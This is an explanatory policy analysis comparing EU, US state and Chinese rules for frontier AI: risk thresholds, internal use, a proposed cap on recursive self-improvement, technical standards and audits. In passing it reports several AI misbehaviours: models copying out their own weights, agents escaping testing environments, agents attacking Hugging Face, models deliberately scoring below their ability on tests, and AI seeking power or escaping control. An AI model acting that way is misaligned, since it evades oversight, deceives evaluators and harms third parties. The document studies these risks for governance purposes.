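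So the company adds safeguards. It can take dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or filter what users send and receive. Under the Code, these safeguards should withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, so the second round of testing should include such attempts. If the result falls to 18%, the company can proceed.

The company must also secure the weights from training until it publishes them or securely deletes them. It sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it will keep out, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The Code counts a model that copies out its own weights as an insider threat.

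One weakness is that the company sets the limit itself. With a limit of 60%, the same model would have passed without any new safeguards. The AI Office can dispute the company's reasoning, but the EU has not set a common figure for acceptable biological risk. A signatory must nevertheless set a measurable limit and stop if the model exceeds it, and none of the three American state laws contains such a rule. SB 53 requires the company to describe how it reviews its safeguards before deployment, but does not require a particular decision. The first version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendments removed the ban.

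### Use inside the company

Between June and September, the company's staff and AI agents work with a model that nobody outside can buy. This period matters because the staff may connect the model to the company's code, its computers and its next training run, often before they have finished the safeguards meant for customers. A company could also decide never to sell its best model. The Governor of California's November announcement mentions dozens of recent escapes from testing environments.

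| Rule | Status | Covers a model that the company never releases? | What it requires for internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Binding law | Yes, from the start of training | A framework that covers internal use; regular summaries of risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding law from January 2027 | Yes, from the start of training | Much the same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding law from January 2027 | Yes | A disclosure statement from 2027; a framework from 2028 |
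| EU AI Act | Binding law | Disputable | If the Act applies, risk assessment, safeguards and security |
| China, Interim Measures | Binding administrative rules | No | Nothing |
| China, AI ethics review measures | Binding administrative rules, on trial | Probably | Review by an ethics committee, and by outside experts for some high-risk work |
| China, draft of March 2024 | Scholars' draft | Yes | Risk assessment and human supervision |

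California's rules are the most explicit. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need to know, and SB 53 exempts them from public records requests. A developer owes a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party. Access for outside evaluators or development partners doesn't count. The public may therefore never learn that a model used only internally exists.

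The duty to report every three months is also weaker than it sounds, because the company summarises "any assessment" and SB 53 doesn't set how often it must make one or how thorough it must be. The framework must cover "extensive" internal use, but the statute doesn't define "extensive". It is unclear whether the term covers a model that fifty engineers run all day, or one engineer running ten thousand copies of it. For an AI agent, the number of copies and the systems they can change are better indicators of the danger than the number of people involved.

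The EU position is less clear. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The company in the example plans to sell its model in Europe, so it has to assess and secure the model during development anyway. A company that keeps its model in-house can argue that it has placed nothing on the market and so has no duties under the Act. One of the Act's recitals gives some support to both sides. It treats a model as outside the market if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. If the company uses its in-house model to write training data for a smaller model that it sells, that use looks essential to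 a product, so the exemption probably doesn't apply. The company's argument is much stronger if the in-house model only helps staff to design the next in-house model, which is the use outsiders would most like to know about.

China's ethics review rules, which took effect in March 2026, come closer to covering in-house models than the Interim Measures, which don't cover them. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* says that an organisation's own ethics committee reviews most AI activities. Outside experts may also have to review some high-risk ones, such as systems that can influence human behaviour, models with a large effect on public opinion, and highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings. A company's own committee is a limited check on that company, and an in-house model that does AI research doesn't obviously belong to any of the high-risk groups.

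The scholars' draft of March 2024 would go further because it covers development. In AGORA's translation, developers and providers would have to assess and explain the safety risks of their products and set up human supervision and audit mechanisms. The draft also encourages developers to build in restrictions that prevent illegal use. According to Legal 500, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led work on a separate model law with a licensing scheme for high-risk AI activities and a dedicated regulator. Such a scheme could require a developer to get permission before starting some research, which no binding law compared here does.

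### Release

When the company is ready to launch in Europe, it sends the AI Office a safety and security model report. The report describes the model's architecture, capabilities and intended operation. It also covers how the company identified, analysed and reduced each risk, and the role of independent evaluators. Most importantly, the company justifies why the remaining risks are acceptable, and should include the conditions under which they would no longer be acceptable. In the virus example, the company would have to report the 40% result as well as the 18%, explain the limit it chose, and say what discovery would make it reconsider.

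California requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a model. The basic report gives the developer's web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A start-up with $300 million in revenue could meet this duty with one page that mentions no dangers. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can publish the whole report in the "system card" that developers already tend to release with a new model. New York and Illinois have the same two tiers.

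A developer may redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Companies must send their full report to a regulator in Europe, whereas California's SB 53 requires them to publish a summary but not to send the full assessment to any state office. Publication lets rival researchers, who may know more than the officials, look for mistakes, but a summary rarely contains enough detail to redo the calculation. For example, an outsider who reads that "novice uplift remained below our threshold" can't tell whether the threshold was 30% or 60%.

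In China, a general chatbot for the public almost certainly counts as a service that can shape public opinion. The company must therefore file with the authorities before launch and, where applicable, complete a security assessment, according to Legal 500. The underlying rules cover the legality of the training data, personal information, unlawful or discriminatory output, complaints and the protection of minors.

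For the assessment, the 2024 version of the technical requirements, known as TC260-003, requires a company to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 of them at random and check that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The 5% limit prevents a model that refuses everything from passing. Most of the listed risks concern content, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". The document only advises providers to pay attention to deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, and sets no pass mark for these risks.

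A Chinese regulator can therefore keep a service offline, a power that European and American officials lack in the ordinary course of a release. But the measured part of the assessment provides little information about catastrophic risk. A model could pass it and still be very useful to someone planning to cause harm with a stored virus. The authorities enforce the filing duty. In April 2026 the national internet regulator began a campaign against unlawful AI applications, which covered failures to file, and in June it opened a public platform for complaints.

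In Congress, Senator Adam Schiff has proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company can release an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford regard this as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. A company might prefer the formal version because a statute would set out what the company has to prove.

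### Later changes and withdrawal

In December the company gives the model new tools to run programs and control a web browser. The weights are the same, but the model can now do things the September assessment didn't cover. The Code treats access to new tools, further training and more computing power per answer as possible reasons to reopen the assessment. If a deliberate change undermines the case for accepting the risks, the company must finish a new assessment and update its model report before it makes the change available. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, in most cases even if it hasn't changed anything, because outsiders keep finding new ways to use old models.

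SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but the company defines what counts as substantial in its own framework. A framework that mentions only retraining would not cover the December tools. The company could then add a browser, a payment account and control over other agents in successive months without publishing a new report. The company must review its framework at least once a year, but the statute still lets it choose the criteria.

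Chinese rules address changes mainly through filing requirements. A provider must update its filing within 10 working days after the registered information changes, and cancel it within 20 working days after ending the service.

Signatories to the Code have a formal duty to monitor their models after release. They collect user reports, watch for incidents and near misses, and give independent evaluators access to the model. If they conclude that a risk is no longer acceptable, they must act, by restricting or withdrawing the model if necessary. SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents and describe how they respond to them, but it does not require them to withdraw a model, however serious the incident.

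When the company withdraws the model in 2029, it closes the public service but still has the weights on its disks. Under the Code, it must protect them until it deletes them. In California, whether it must do so depends on the meaning of "unreleased model weights", which probably includes weights that the company kept to itself while selling access to the model. If the company had published the weights in 2027, withdrawal would have almost no effect, since anyone with a copy could keep using it. This is a good reason to require a stricter assessment before an open-weight release than before any other.

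### California's proposal for testing at every stage

California's non-binding recommendations of November 2026 would change most of the arrangements above. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. For the model in the example, that would mean outside checks in February and June as well as September, and again when it gets its new tools.

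The baseline standards are supposed to apply to "all AI companies", but UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. The narrower reading makes more sense, because a firm that sells an appointment-booking bot has no training stages to inspect.

It is easier to act on a problem found early in training, when it threatens only the training plan, than on one found after the company has announced a release date and customers and investors are waiting. However, a half-trained model may perform badly on a test of a dangerous skill and then acquire that skill in the last weeks of training, so an early pass is weak evidence of safety. Frequent testing also gives more outsiders access to valuable weights, which any of them could leak. I think these drawbacks justify keeping the early tests light and the final one thorough, as the Code does, but not skipping the early tests.

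### The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement

California's report recommends requiring companies to disclose how much computing power they use for automated AI research, and giving the state power to limit it. The recommendation addresses recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design their successors. AI agents already write code for the companies that build them. If they did all the work of developing the next model, that model could do the same work better, and progress might accelerate with every generation. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and strongly supports the plan, says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would report each quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AIs doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

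The first argument for a cap is the speed of AI progress. Wiblin says full recursive self-improvement (RSI) might be possible by the summer of 2027, and that progress could then be two to twenty times as fast as it is now. At ten times the current pace, the three months between California's internal-use summaries would bring as much progress as thirty months do today. Safety testing, legislation and repairs to vulnerable software would fall behind. The governor's office adds that people could lose track of how the technology develops because they would no longer make or fully understand the design choices.

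Nobody has observed full RSI, so the dates are guesses, many of them from people who were already worried, but they have some basis. Hashim and colleagues cite a report that AI has dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development work, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. They also quote Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one third on the current trajectory. A much lower chance would still justify giving the state the power, though not necessarily using it at once. The agencies can't hire people and learn to read the reports in the middle of an acceleration, so they need time beforehand.

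A cap would also leave much of a company's business unaffected. The company could keep selling its existing models and might have more computing power to serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical disclosures. Without a cap, a company uses 66% of its computing power for research into more capable models, while under a cap it uses 20% for that research and 51% to serve customers.

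One objection is that the cap might slow useful research. Agents that design better models can also look for security holes, test safeguards and study how models go wrong, and a cap on all automated AI research would restrict this work too. An exemption for safety research would help, but it would give companies a reason to label other work as safety research. Another objection is that a single state can't slow AI development worldwide. If California slows its own companies while Chinese ones continue, it may lose the lead that makes its rules matter. Wiblin replies that companies can't move their researchers out of California within months, and that state law can, within limits, apply to firms that merely do business there. This addresses relocation in the short run, but California still couldn't regulate a developer in Hangzhou that does no business in the state.

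A third difficulty is that officials would have to act before they have enough evidence. As Ziosi describes the general problem, acting early may entrench a bad policy, and waiting may leave people exposed. The usual answer of waiting for more data is weaker here, because the data may arrive only once the process is too fast to control. Still, the need for data suggests starting with disclosure. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a milder federal proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. It would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models but would not impose a cap. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, also a proposal, would add RSI as a category of catastrophic risk.

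### What the state would have to measure

The governor's announcement defines RSI as a model designing its successor "without human input". This definition would be nearly useless as a legal trigger, because a company could have one employee approve each design and claim human input. A cap on the share of computing power avoids this problem because it can apply long before humans stop being involved. But a cap needs other definitions, and Wiblin says drafters have to define AI research so that companies can't avoid the cap by relabeling their work.

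Suppose the company has 100 million GPU-hours in a quarter, where a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip. Its research agents use 2 million of them to read, plan and write code, and the experiments they launch use another 20 million. The agents' share is 2% if the law counts only their own running time, and 22% if it also counts the experiments. If the law doesn't specify which to use, companies could choose the lower figure, which leaves out the experiments that produce most of the improvement.

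A percentage cap also does not limit the total compute used for automated research. With a cap of 20%, the company may use 20 million GPU-hours for this research in that quarter. If it owns three times as many equivalent chips a year later, the same cap allows 60 million. A state that wants to limit the pace of research would have to lower the percentage as companies grow, or cap the total. Better algorithms can also speed up research under the same cap, because each GPU-hour then yields more.

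Dean and Larsen propose a way to collect the figures. A company would log every computing job with its GPU-hours, type of chip, user, model, data and purpose. It would convert the hours to a common unit, since the newest chips do far more work per hour than old ones, and sort the jobs into research that makes models more capable and everything else. The research category is broader than California's because it includes capability research that humans do. The public would see only the totals. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies have a strong incentive to cheat. With further checks, they argue, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, which would be enough to confirm a cut from 66% to 20%, though a small breach might stay hidden. The 6% is their own estimate, and a real audit could well do worse.

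Regulators could instead measure the results of research. *AI #197*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure for pacing development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model. Relabelling research doesn't change it. But base models are measured before reinforcement learning and other later training, so the figure would miss any large gains from that training or from better tools. It also becomes available only after the company has trained the model. I would use it to check the computing records. A steep fall in perplexity at a company that reports little research would be a reason to inspect its logs.

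The cap may be dropped when the bill is drafted. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the recommendations and named standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but Wiblin noticed that he left out the cap. Companies could also challenge it in court as a restriction on speech or an attempt to regulate activity outside California. Timing is another problem, because an ordinary bill that passes in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, after the summer that Wiblin worries about. An urgency bill takes effect when signed but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses, which the Democrats can reach only if nearly all of them vote for it. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority but would take effect about three months after the session ends.

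## Who sets the technical safety standards

A law can require a developer to reduce severe risks without specifying which tests to run, what results are good enough or which safeguards to add. A technical standard supplies those details. In building law, for example, a statute may require that people have time to escape a fire, and a standard then specifies how many minutes a door must survive in a furnace at a given temperature. Without the standard, the builder and the inspector could disagree about whether the door is safe and have no agreed test to settle it.

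Frontier AI laws impose many general duties but almost no specific technical tests. The American states let each developer write its own standard and then require the developer to follow it. The EU's Code of Practice gives developers a common document to follow. Chinese regulators draw on standards from state-led committees. California's November report proposes that the state write a binding minimum standard for all large developers.

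### The developer's own standard

Companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first ones to September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such a policy, and four more joined them later. METR counted twelve companies that had published one. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 then made the practice mandatory for large developers.

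SB 53 requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". New York and Illinois follow the same pattern. But a duty to describe an approach is much weaker than a duty to meet a standard. A company that explains at length why it found no existing standard suitable would probably comply. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee similarly noted in its analysis that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage the risks.

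Stronger wording would not have helped much in 2025, because there were few technical safety standards to incorporate. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard for managing AI in an organisation, covers matters such as responsibilities, documentation and internal audits, but it has no test for whether a model can help someone make a virus.

SB 53 doesn't give anyone the job of updating the standards either. The California Department of Technology's yearly review must take account of "widely accepted national and international standards", according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, but it covers only the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law "lacks updateability". The group wants a federal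 law to let agencies start a formal standard-setting process and hold companies to the resulting standards. Agencies could begin with the best practices that companies have already promised to follow.

Outsiders can grade the safety frameworks that companies write. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk-management standards in AI and other high-risk industries. The state laws set no minimum score. A framework could fail most of the 65 criteria and still satisfy SB 53 if it covered the subjects the law lists and the company followed it.

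### The Code of Practice and harmonised standards

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but unlike an ordinary industry pledge, it has legal effect. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a provider of a model with systemic risk may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. The provider has to follow the Code, not just sign it, and the AI Office can ask for evidence that it does. In return, the provider knows in advance which measures the regulator will look for.

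A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same duties under the Act. It must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission", in the passage that METR quotes. It might show that its own testing programme finds the same dangers by a different method. The Commission's guidelines suggest that such a company compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and they warn that it may receive more requests for information. The Code therefore influences even companies that rejected it, because it is the obvious standard for judging their alternatives.

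OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies can also sign only some chapters. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it can still cite the Code for its safety duties but must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

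Harmonised standards would replace the Code as the easiest way to prove compliance. European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request, and they take full effect once the Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal. A company that meets one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators must assume it has met the corresponding legal duty unless they can show otherwise. This is stronger protection than the Code gives. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a company that met a standard for cyberattack tests only would still have to prove separately that it had dealt with biological risk.

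Standards bodies work by consensus and often take years, while AI models change every few months. Large developers can also afford to send engineers to all the meetings, which a university department or small charity usually can't. If the standards organisations deliver nothing, or something inadequate, the Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" itself, so a system that starts with voluntary evidence could end with requirements written by a public authority.

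For now, the Code mostly standardises the procedure for assessing risk. Each signatory chooses its own risk limit, so an engineer can't tell from the Code alone how much risk is acceptable.

### China's committees and the Governance Framework

China's main standards body for AI safety is the National Cybersecurity Standardization Technical Committee (TC260), which works closely with the cyberspace regulator. Most of its standards are labelled GB/T, which means they are recommended. According to China Briefing, a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira, regulators often use recommended standards to check compliance with binding rules, including the Interim Measures on generative AI. State-owned customers may also require conformity in their tenders before the law requires it.

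For example, TC260 first issued its question bank requirements for chatbots as a technical document, TC260-003. A recommended national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Neither is a law, but a company that wants to launch a public chatbot has a strong reason to meet the pass marks because the authorities can delay its filing. Regulators can therefore tighten their demands quickly, but outsiders can't easily tell when a recommendation has become compulsory because no official act marks the change.

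In July 2026, TC260 published a draft method for grading AI applications. A developer would consider where the application is used, what task it does and how capable and autonomous it is, then combine the probability and severity of harm to assign one of five grades, from low to "extraordinarily major". If more than one grade applies, the application gets the most severe. For example, an application with a low risk of bad content and a major risk of physical damage would be graded major. Because the draft grades applications, it would barely cover a model that a company trains and keeps to itself. It also attaches no duties to the grades, though regulators could add heavier filing or licensing requirements later.

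Loss of control appears more prominently in another series of documents, the AI Safety Governance Framework. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes the first two versions:

- The version of September 2024 warned that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.
- The version of September 2025 added that intelligence might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap before this happened. It also adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

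The 2024 text already included loss of control, although China Briefing credits the 2025 version with adding it. The 2025 version also treats the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk. An expert commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website linked the new principle to threats to human survival. That is closer to the worries of American safety researchers than Beijing's public criticism of them would suggest.

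Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026. It updates the classification of risks and recommends technical safeguards and governance measures, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). None of the three versions is law, so no regulator can fine a company merely for ignoring the framework. The framework is a guide to what the committees will standardise next.

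In May 2026, China's cyberspace regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. It calls on developers to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. CNA reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, and quotes Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, as saying that it would be the first in the world. A mandatory standard binds companies directly, so regulators would no longer need to rely on another law to apply it. If the standard contains measurable tests of whether an operator can stop an agent, China will have a more specific rule on stopping agents than the EU or any American state.

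### A minimum written by the state

California's November report would move the state from the first of these approaches to a much stricter one. The Governor of California summarises the principle as "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards". The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that the 85-page plan is also meant to be a template for federal rules. No agency yet has the power to issue such standards.

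Under the plan, the state would write minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, which CalMatters says would refer to national and international ones. Licensed verification organisations would turn these into test procedures, according to UA.News. For instance, the state might require that a model give no substantial help to an amateur who wants to make a pathogen, and the verifier would design the experiment to check this. This would keep fast-changing technical details out of the rulebook, but much of the strictness would depend on the verifier. Two verifiers could test the same standard in very different ways unless the state also sets rules for the tests.

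The state could build on existing drafts. Wiblin notes that the report cites the work of Guidelight AI Standards with approval, and he considers Guidelight's drafts the best available. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, specifically praised the pairing of government-defined minimums with independent verification. Support from Wiblin and AVERI is useful evidence that specialists think this division of work makes sense, but it is weak evidence about whether the standards will be good, since nobody has written them yet.

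Who would write the standards is also undecided. The version of SB 813 that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed would have had a commission set both minimum compliance standards and "advanced safety standards". Legislators could assign the new baseline standards to such a commission or to an existing agency. Either will need staff who can follow an argument with a developer's own scientists, and who are expensive to hire.

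ARI (2026) proposes a milder version in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Covered developers would keep their own published frameworks, but the federal government would hold every framework to minimum standards. Each developer would still explain how it meets the minimum, and could promise more. ARI accepts that much of the expertise is inside the laboratories and asks only that developers not set the standards alone.

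Developers have proposed a standards body of their own. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described one that the government would back and the laboratories would fund. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, independent members would hold a majority on its board. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported in September that the three companies were planning such a body.

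Both plans are modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, generally has to approve FINRA's rules. An AI body with a similar supervisor could produce standards close to a government-set minimum, with industry paying for the work. Without a supervisor, its members could weaken a rule that had become inconvenient, much as a single company can now weaken its own.

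### How much biological risk is acceptable?

Suppose a developer has a model that helps amateurs with laboratory work, and its managers want to know how much help with a dangerous virus is too much. Each system gives them a different answer:

| System | Status | What the developer learns | Who chooses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Binding law; New York and Illinois not yet in effect | Expert-level help that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is a catastrophic risk, and the framework must describe thresholds | The developer |
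| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary commitment, usable as evidence under a binding act | Biological weapons are a mandatory subject of assessment, and the developer needs a measurable limit with a safety margin | The developer, subject to challenge by the AI Office |
| China, Governance Framework and TC260-003 | Not law; regulators may use technical standards as benchmarks | Help with biological weapons is a recognised danger, without a pass mark | No common limit |
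| California's November report | Proposal | The state would set baseline standards; its announcement gives no figure | The state |

The American figure of 50 casualties defines how large a disaster must be before the law counts it as catastrophic. It is not a safety limit, since a model that would kill 49 people is plainly unacceptable, while one with a one-in-a-billion chance of contributing to 51 deaths may well be acceptable. The statute sets no probability of such a disaster above which the developer must act.

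A numerical threshold would not be enough without a method of measurement. Suppose 16 of 40 amateurs (40%) complete a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure with access to the model, while 6 of 40 (15%) do so with only a search engine. One company might cap the success rate at 30%, another might cap the increase at 30 percentage points, and a third might require that the model not triple an amateur's chances. All three could truthfully say they have a strict quantitative threshold, but the model would fail the first and pass the other two, because the increase is 25 points and the ratio is about 2.7.

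Chance also matters in a trial this small. The usual 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups is

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 40 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 40) ≈ 0.19

so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 44 percentage points. If a standard capped the increase at 20 points, nobody could tell from this experiment whether the model complied. With the same success rates, the testers would need roughly 565 people in each group before the margin fell to five points. A useful standard must therefore specify the size of the trial and what happens when the result is unclear. The cautious rule is to treat an unclear result as a failure, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a bigger trial.

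Regulators would not want to publish the details of such a test, since these might help people who intend harm, but they could still publish the limit. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that for decades American export rules set public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She contrasts this with the 2026 federal review of frontier models, which had operated without published criteria and whose framework the White House said it would keep secret. Under such a review, a developer learns what is acceptable only when officials object to something.

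### Immature science and loosened promises

Opponents of fixed standards argue that nobody knows enough to write them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends the voluntary White House commitments of 2026 on similar grounds. Under those commitments, companies would choose their own controls, outside auditors would check them, and the government would avoid rules so detailed that they harm innovation.

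The biological example supports part of this. Reasonable experts could disagree about the limit, the measure and the stand-in procedure, and a legislature that fixed all three in a statute would probably regret it. An outdated standard can also do harm. Suppose Europe adopted a harmonised test based on a set of virology questions, and models later learned to score below their real ability on tests. A developer whose model passed would have the presumption of conformity, which the Commission would have to rebut before acting. Without a standard, the developer would have to make its own case for compliance.

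But the argument is weaker for standards that don't involve a danger threshold. Computer security has decades of practice behind it, so a regulator could already require strict access controls and logs for model weights. It could also standardize test conditions. Testers should, for example, have a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and should report the number of participants and the raw results. These rules would make the companies' self-chosen thresholds easier to compare, which would give the regulator some of the evidence it needs to set a common threshold.

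A different weakness of self-written standards is that the company can drop its commitments, as Anthropic did in 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had contained a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed it. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy added regular risk reports and safety roadmaps, so outsiders may now learn more about the company's risks, but they can rely less on it to pause development.

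SB 53, which had been in force for less than two months, did not prevent the change. If the pledge was part of the framework that the law enforces, Anthropic only had to publish and justify the change. The duty to comply with the statutory framework didn't cover the pledge if it appeared only in a separate voluntary policy. Anthropic has also signed the Code of Practice, which still forbids signatories to proceed when they judge the risk unacceptable, although the company could try to revise its own criteria and defend the revision to the AI Office.

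Defenders of self-written standards can argue that developers must be free to correct mistakes, which is a good reason to allow revisions based on evidence. A company that discovers its biological test greatly exaggerates the danger, for example, shouldn't have to keep the old threshold. But this argument doesn't justify revising a standard because of a rival's position in the race, since that position doesn't affect whether a model is dangerous.

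The change is better evidence of competitive pressure than of bad faith. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, and if they are less careful, the pause may do little for public safety. Anthropic could sincerely believe this and still be unable to keep its promise. A minimum legal standard that binds all the leading developers removes much of the difficulty, because no company subject to the law can gain by going below it. It helps less against a developer abroad, and a state that feared losing to one could weaken its standards for the same reason Anthropic did.

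The strongest case is therefore for a short binding minimum, with companies freer to set their own commitments above it. The minimum could begin with security and test conditions, then add danger thresholds that expire after a year or two unless the regulator renews them and gives its reasons. Developers could adopt stricter rules at once but would need outside approval to go below the minimum. The same approval rule should not apply to every commitment, because companies would have good reason not to make ambitious commitments they could never withdraw.

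## Audits, outside testing and inspection

A minimum standard does little unless someone outside the company checks whether the company meets it. In a compliance audit, an outsider compares the company's records with the company's own framework and the law. In a model test, an outsider tries to make the model do something dangerous. In an inspection, a public authority uses a legal right to demand answers, documents or access.

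A company can pass one of these checks and fail another, although people often call all of them "audits". Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model promises that outside biologists will test it, and that it will launch only if novices complete less than 20% of the steps in the stand-in procedure. The biologists measure 18%, and the company launches. A compliance auditor reads the signed results and correctly finds that the company kept its promise. Then a second team of biologists, with more time and better prompts, gets novices to 35%, which shows that the company released a dangerous model even though it complied with its framework.

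A company could also break its framework by skipping the test, even if its model is harmless. The auditor and the biologists could both miss that the computers used to test the company's AI agents can reach the open internet, while an inspector who can demand the network records might notice. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleges a failure of this kind at OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office says the company used "a flawed and exploitable testing environment" to test models it knew were dangerous.

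| Instrument | Status | Compliance audit | Outside test of the model | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Binding law | Not required | Not required; large developers disclose how far outsiders took part | Attorney General's general powers |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding law from January 2027 | Not required | As in California | Attorney General's general powers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding law; audits from January 2028 | Every year | As in California | Attorney General's general powers |
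| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Binding law; voluntary code | Not required | The Code expects one before most releases | AI Office, including its own tests |
| China, Interim Measures | Binding administrative rules | Not required | Regulators question the service before launch | Regulators |
| Agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary commitment | None | By the centre | None |
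| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary commitment | By an outside auditor | None | None |
| California's November report | Proposal | Yes | At every stage | The state would receive unredacted findings |

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days to hire its auditor.

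The auditor must have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety, be independent of the company and have no financial conflicts, according to the National Law Review. Few organisations easily meet both the expertise and independence requirements. A big accounting firm knows how to audit but may never have tested whether a model can help someone create a virus. Specialist testing groups have run such tests many times, but the developer being audited may well have paid them for some of that work. The first dispute under the law could well be over whether past testing fees count as a financial conflict.

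The auditor assesses whether the company has substantially complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work. Internal controls are procedures that make people follow a rule, such as a system that blocks a launch until a named manager has signed the risk assessment. The auditor can't tell from the public framework whether such a system exists, so they need the unredacted assessments, the sign-offs, the access logs and time with the staff who run the controls.

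Auditors can't read every record, so their findings depend heavily on the sample they check. Suppose a company's framework requires a safety review before each new internal use of a model, and the company skipped the review for 10 of its 200 new uses in a year. An auditor who checks 20 of the 200 at random has a 34% chance of missing all 10. With a sample of 60, the chance is under 3%. A report that found no violations therefore means little unless it gives the sample size.

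Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted version of the report. It must also send the results to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Two notes in the National Law Review differ on which version these officials receive. One says the company files the same redacted report that it publishes, while the other says the state gets the full report. If the auditor found that a contractor could copy the weights, the company would have a good reason to redact the details from the public version, but the officials would need them.

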